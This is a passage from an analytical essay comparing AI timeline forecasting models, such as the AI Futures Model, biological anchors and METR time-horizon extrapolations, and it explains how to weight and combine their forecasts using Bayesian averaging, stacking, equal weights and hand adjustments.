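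The newer AI Futures Model has a shorter track record. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI had improved at coding faster than expected over the previous three to five months, which is most of the time since the model's release. It responded by changing the model's inputs but kept the equations the same.

### The older models based on compute

The developers of the AI Futures Model think that Moravec's method of comparing computers with the brain has held up surprisingly well. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used it to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which few of their contemporaries would have found plausible. But Moravec's own first predicted date, 2010, was wrong. It is too early to score Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions, and people are more likely to remember old forecasts that still look reasonable.

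Biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model are more complex, and events have already tested some of their inputs. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, so they more or less predicted the recent wave of data-centre building. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed efficiency would grow by 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%.

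This one error has a large effect, because better algorithms take 26 years to increase effective compute a thousandfold at 30% a year but just over six at 200%.

The retrospective traces Cotra's figure mainly to one paper, which measured how quickly algorithms had improved at matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it. Progress at the frontier of AI was much faster. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. She had also rounded it down, and several smaller errors pushed the forecast in the same direction.

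The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist warned early on that Cotra's complicated model might really depend on one or two parameters. He was right about how the model could fail, but he focused on the wrong parameter, Moore's law (the long-run trend in computer chips), and mentioned algorithmic progress only as a second example.

The Full Takeoff Model's record supports the same conclusion. New inputs moved its forecast for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while its structure stayed the same. The newer date isn't a successful prediction, because AGI hasn't arrived and the new inputs include data that Davidson didn't have.

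A model with fewer parameters would have had the same problem if it had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year. Cotra's other inputs didn't prevent this error, but her model's detail let critics find it afterwards. If she had published only a date, critics could have seen that it looked too late, but not why.

### Controlled tests on benchmarks and time horizons

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a cleaner comparison of smaller and larger models, though for benchmark scores and not for milestone dates. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks. Their simplest method predicts a score in one step,

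score = σ(ax + b),

where x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. It has two fitted numbers. The larger method first predicts a general measure of ability, z = cx + d, and then converts it into a score, σ(ez + f), so it has four.

The two measures of ability tested were an Elo rating and PC-1. The Elo rating comes from people choosing between two AI systems' answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best summarizes the differences between systems.

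The researchers divided the language models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the leading systems, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Error from compute | Error from release date |
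|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 4 | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 4, plus the weights in PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error by about a quarter in forecasts based on release date, but increased it by about two-thirds in forecasts based on compute. The best and worst results both came from two-step methods, so the number of parameters was a poor guide to accuracy.

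The extra step can help because it uses more data. Pimpale and colleagues used all the available language models to fit the relationship between ability and scores, but only the leading ones to fit the trend in ability. Adding a mechanism to a timeline model brings no such benefit unless the mechanism comes with its own data.

They warned that the results are noisy. Few systems were at the frontier, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts several years ahead would be.

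In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict time horizons that METR hadn't yet published. They estimated each AI system's general ability from ten benchmarks, using two parameters per benchmark, and then fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon. Only eight systems had the METR measurements needed to fit the line.

At first the method put Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because Opus had scored extremely well on a single benchmark of abstract puzzles. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding it changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus. When a model has so many parameters and is fitted to so few systems, adding one more system can change its forecast a great deal.

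The forecaster hadn't trusted the first result either, because companies may publish the scores that make their systems look good. The forecaster had guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6, and a poll of the forecaster's followers gave 7.9 hours. METR's estimate was higher than both, at just under 12 hours, while the shared-slope estimate of a little over 8 hours was between the forecaster's guess and the poll. The two-parameter trend with a four-month doubling time gave 7.2 hours, which was nearly as close to METR's estimate as the poll was.

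SWE-bench Verified offers another rough comparison, because three groups published forecasts for it.

| Forecast | Prediction | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, two steps through Elo | 87% by January 2026 | 81% at the end of 2025 |

All three forecasts were too high. The four-parameter extrapolation missed by about as much as the survey and by less than AI 2027, but AI 2027's forecast was for an earlier date. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their extrapolation to be too low, if anything, because it ignored the gains from letting AI systems reason for longer.

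None of these evaluations compares a timeline model that has few parameters with one that has many on the same outcomes, using the same scoring rule. Pimpale and colleagues' test comes closest, but its largest model is much simpler than Kwa's and has no feedback from AI to research. The existing records therefore can't show whether a model with eight parameters forecasts better than one with 33.

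### Evidence from inside AI companies

Data from AI companies have begun to test the research feedback loop, which matters most for the larger timeline models. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In both gradings, the speedup was well behind pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario, more than their estimate of how fast it was growing.

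In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi considered this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

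The two figures measure slightly different things. AI 2027's 1.9 is for software research, whereas METR estimated the pace of improvement in finished AI systems on well-defined tasks. METR warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

If the estimate is right, it is a problem for Kwa's model. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With labour's exponent at 0.21, that would require an uplift of about 16, or 94% automation. Even with the highest exponent in Kwa's range, 0.35, it would require an uplift of more than 5. The low end of METR's range fits the model much better, since it requires an uplift of only about 1.9 with the higher exponent. One company's results over a year can't refute the model,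 but they suggest that it may underestimate AI labour's effect on research.

Other company data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of real research work. He argues that both AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in that work. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

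Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with results a computer can check. If he is right, a simple trend and a complex simulation that both start from METR's horizons will share the error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. However, he used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The benchmark horizons are also becoming harder to use for scoring. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. A one-month horizon is about ten times that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

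## How should several models be used together?

A forecaster with several timeline models doesn't have to choose between them. The usual alternative is a weighted mixture, in which the probability of each date is

p(date) = w₁ × p₁(date) + w₂ × p₂(date) + …

with weights that add up to 1. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a weight of 0.3 means that 30% of the runs come from that model. The models have to forecast the same milestone, so anyone who wants to mix Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model must first decide how 99% automation of AI research relates to an Automated Coder. They must also choose the weight, which is a further parameter that neither model's count includes.

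### Three ways to choose the weights

Bayesian model averaging gives each model a weight proportional to

prior probability × marginal likelihood.

A model's prior probability is how likely the forecaster thought it was before seeing the data. If two models have equal priors and the data are twice as probable under one as under the other, that model gets two-thirds of the weight.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) argues that Bayesian model averaging is appropriate only when one of the candidate models is true. Otherwise, as data accumulate, the method gives nearly all the weight to the model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. This is a drawback for timeline modelers, who regard their own models as rough approximations.

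The weights can also depend on choices that hardly affect the predictions. If the data place a parameter between −1 and 1, widening its prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 barely changes the estimate but cuts the model's marginal likelihood roughly tenfold.

Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture best at predicting left-out data points. The weights maximize

Σ ln (w₁ × p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ × p₂(yᵢ) + …).

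The third method is to give every model the same weight.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Two models with no fitted parameters each forecast ten events. The first gave the actual outcome a 50% probability in six cases and 10% in the other four. The second gave it 10% in those six and 50% in the other four. The last column of the table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each mixture gave the actual outcomes.

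| Method | Weight on the first model | Typical probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging, equal priors | 96% | 27% |
| Stacking | 65% | 31% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 30% |

With a hundred events in the same proportions, Bayesian averaging would give the first model nearly all the weight, while stacking would still give it 65%. Stacking weights depend mainly on how often a model does better, and much less on the margin. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) adds that the weights tend to be more lopsided when the models are more similar. A large stacking weight can therefore come from a tiny advantage, as it did for the kinked line, which got 64% of the weight on METR's data.

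### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the example, equal weights do almost as well as stacking, even though stacking used the outcomes to set its weights. Economic forecasters have found the same result so often that Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the most studied explanation is that forecasters must estimate the best weights from limited data, and their estimates can be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

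The possible gain is often small as well. For an average of two single-date forecasts with no systematic bias, the best weight on the first is

(σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the forecasts' typical errors and σ₁₂ is the covariance of those errors. If the typical errors are two years and three years, and the errors are unrelated, the best weight is 9/13, or 69%. The average then has a typical error of 1.66 years, compared with 1.80 years for equal weights. Knowing the perfect weight would reduce the error by only 8%, and a badly estimated weight could easily increase it by more.

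It also takes a lot of data to show that equal weights are wrong. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated cases in which the best weight on one model was 25%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test failed more than half the time to detect that the estimated weights were better than equal ones. Estimating the weights and the models' parameters together can avoid this problem, but that doesn't help when most of the parameters are guesses.

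Forecasters can't estimate weights for timeline models from observed arrival dates, because there are none yet. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they depend on which models the forecaster lists. For example, someone who lists three versions of the AI Futures Model and one revenue extrapolation gives the AI Futures Model three-quarters of the weight.

### Agreement between models that share inputs

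Averaging reduces error because separate mistakes partly cancel, whereas a shared mistake stays in the average. If n forecasts each have a typical error σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has a typical error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

Averaging three forecasts that are each typically off by two years reduces the typical error to 1.15 years if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 1.86 years, and averaging a hundred such forecasts would only reduce it to 1.79.

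Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model share a projection of computing power, so averaging their forecasts would keep any mistake in that projection. Shared mistakes can also make it pointless to include the less accurate forecast in an average. In the example with typical errors of two and three years, the best weight on the more accurate forecast is 69% if the errors are uncorrelated and 100% if their correlation is two-thirds.

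### A mixture of 2030 and 2033

Suppose two models' forecasts are bell curves, one centred on the start of 2030 and the other on the start of 2033, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The table gives dates as decimals, so 2030.6 is about seven months into 2030.

| Weight on the 2030 model | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2030.0 | 2028.1 to 2031.9 | 3.8 |
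| 75% | 2030.6 | 2028.3 to 2033.5 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 2031.5 | 2028.7 to 2034.3 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 2032.4 | 2029.5 to 2034.7 | 5.2 |
| 0% | 2033.0 | 2031.1 to 2034.9 | 3.8 |

Each shift of 25 percentage points in weight from one model to the other moves the median by seven to eleven months. The even mixture is also more than 40% wider than either model alone, because it includes the uncertainty about which model to believe.

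Suppose one forecaster initially gives the 2030 model a weight of 80% and another gives it 20%, so their medians are a little over two years apart. If new data are 1.2 times as probable under the 2030 model, Bayesian averaging raises the two weights to 83% and 23%, and the medians are still a little over two years apart. If the data were instead 100 times as probable under the 2030 model, the weights would rise to 99.8% and 96%, and the forecasters would nearly agree.

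Several growth curves fit the time-horizon data about equally well, so a forecaster who averages them will end up with weights close to the ones they started with.

### Epoch AI's weights in 2023

In 2023, before METR published its time-horizon trend, Epoch AI combined five published timeline models using subjective weights. Eight of its staff judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged the results across the eight people.

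| Model | Average weight | Individual weights | Model's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 14% to 83% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 28% | 8% to 50% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions, from past changes in how economies produce things | 16% | 4% to 29% | after 2100 |
| Insights, from the rate of major discoveries | 3% | 0% to 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation, or simulating a human brain | 3% | 0% to 7% | 2064 |

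The staff generally preferred models that use detailed trends in computing and algorithms to models that rely on broad historical rates. They made an exception for brain emulation, which they gave little weight because it has little to do with current AI progress and relied on computing projections that had turned out wrong.

The weighted mixture had a median of 2089, 37 years later than Cotra's, because almost half the weight went to models with medians after 2100. Its 10th percentile was 2032, only a year later than hers. The forecast would have been very different with some individuals' weights. Applied to the models' probabilities, one person's weights imply about a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and another's imply about 41%.

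Epoch separately combined five judgment-based forecasts. It gave 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, 23% to the forecasting site Metaculus, 17% to Cotra's personal forecast, 12% to the writer Holden Karnofsky and 8% to a survey of AI researchers. The staff trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus largely because they knew of the forecasting records of both.

For this group, Epoch took a weighted geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. The two methods can give very different results. If two equally weighted forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 50%, the average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

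Epoch averaged the models' probabilities because it treated each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions were right. That reasoning doesn't apply to people's overall forecasts, which already allow for several sets of assumptions. These judgment-based forecasts had a median of 2045 as a group. Epoch warned that the models' combined dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more so to how the models were combined.

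The two groups also overlapped. Cotra's personal forecast was an update of her biological anchors model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models under review. Anyone who averaged 2089 with 2045 would have counted biological anchors more than once.

### Adjusting the AI Futures Model by hand

When Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Model in December 2025, they got their final, "all-things-considered" forecasts by adjusting its output for what the model leaves out, rather than by mixing it with a second explicit model.

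Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because he thought the model probably had undiscovered limitations and mistakes. He also thought a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress, whereas the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. But he forecast a faster takeoff, raising the chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which could shorten that period.

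Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030 and widened both ends of the distribution. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. He wanted to be cautious, and he suspected that recent progress had come from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, at a pace they couldn't sustain. He also had private information that pointed towards earlier dates.

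Such adjustments resemble mixing in a second, vaguer model. According to the AI Futures Project, its forecaster Brendan Halstead thought in August 2026 that the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. Giving the model 80% weight and an alternative model 20% would produce about the same numbers if the alternative's chances for those dates were 20% and 40%.

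### Three anchors for one model

The August 2026 update also combined three methods, which the AI Futures Project calls anchors, for determining the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The part of the model that adds up human and AI coding labour has three settings: present uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. Each anchor determines that capability level differently.

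The time-horizon anchor is the model's original method, which extends METR's trend to the required horizon.

With the revenue anchor, the forecaster guesses what the leading AI company's annual revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives. A fitted curve converts revenue into capability. If Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by about 15 points a year, the curve implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At 6-fold growth, revenue takes 2.6 years to increase a hundredfold, compared with two years at tenfold growth.

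With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters how fast the gain from AI tools is doubling instead of such a threshold. This rate determines how quickly AI must be taking over coding tasks, and the model then calculates the capability level at which AI can replace the coders.

Each forecaster chooses weights for the three anchors, and uplift gets the most weight. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the model's website as giving it 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast. The forecasters favored uplift because they found it easier to judge how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and because they expected uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon as effective compute rises. They kept the time horizon, which Kwa had criticized in METR's note, because it is easier to measure than uplift.

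Revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the blog pointed out that wider adoption and generous financing could keep revenue rising without any gain in capability, or that competition could hold it down despite such gains.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident in the result. He also moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the pace of events relative to AI 2027.

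The agreement between the three anchors' dates justifies only a little extra confidence. The anchors set the required capability in different ways, and a forecaster who badly misjudges the required horizon may still judge uplift well. But all three then use the same projections of computing power and staff and the same research feedback loop. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will move later. The same person also chose the inputs for all three.

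Agreement between forecasters raises the same problem. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift was growing, so averaging his forecast with Lifland's would count some of Lifland's opinion twice. Even so, a reader discussing the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that the two forecasts hadn't converged, although Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts was less than two and a half years away. Lifland found this "somewhat concerning".

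In November 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its August forecast with another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

### Judgments outside the parameter count

One objection to these weights and adjustments is that they are judgment calls not included in any parameter count. Three anchors need two freely chosen weights, since the third follows from the other two, and Lifland's December adjustment added at least two more numbers. That adjustment moved his median by about a year and a half, not much less than the roughly two-year gap between the AI Futures Model and Kwa's version with 25 fewer parameters. A forecaster can also use an adjustment to return to a date they already preferred, and readers can't check an adjustment that relies on private information.

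Adjusting a model's forecast takes judgment, but so does leaving it unadjusted, which gives the model all the weight and implies more trust in it than its makers have. The AI 2027 model's output for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors. The developers later found mistakes that had made the model's dates too early. This supports making some adjustment, though it is a single case, and Lifland judged 2030 the better forecast before any superhuman coder had arrived to test it.

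The objection is strongest when a forecaster publishes only the final date. In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the model's output next to their adjusted forecasts, so a reader who rejects Lifland's allowance for unknown errors can use the model's date of late 2030 instead.
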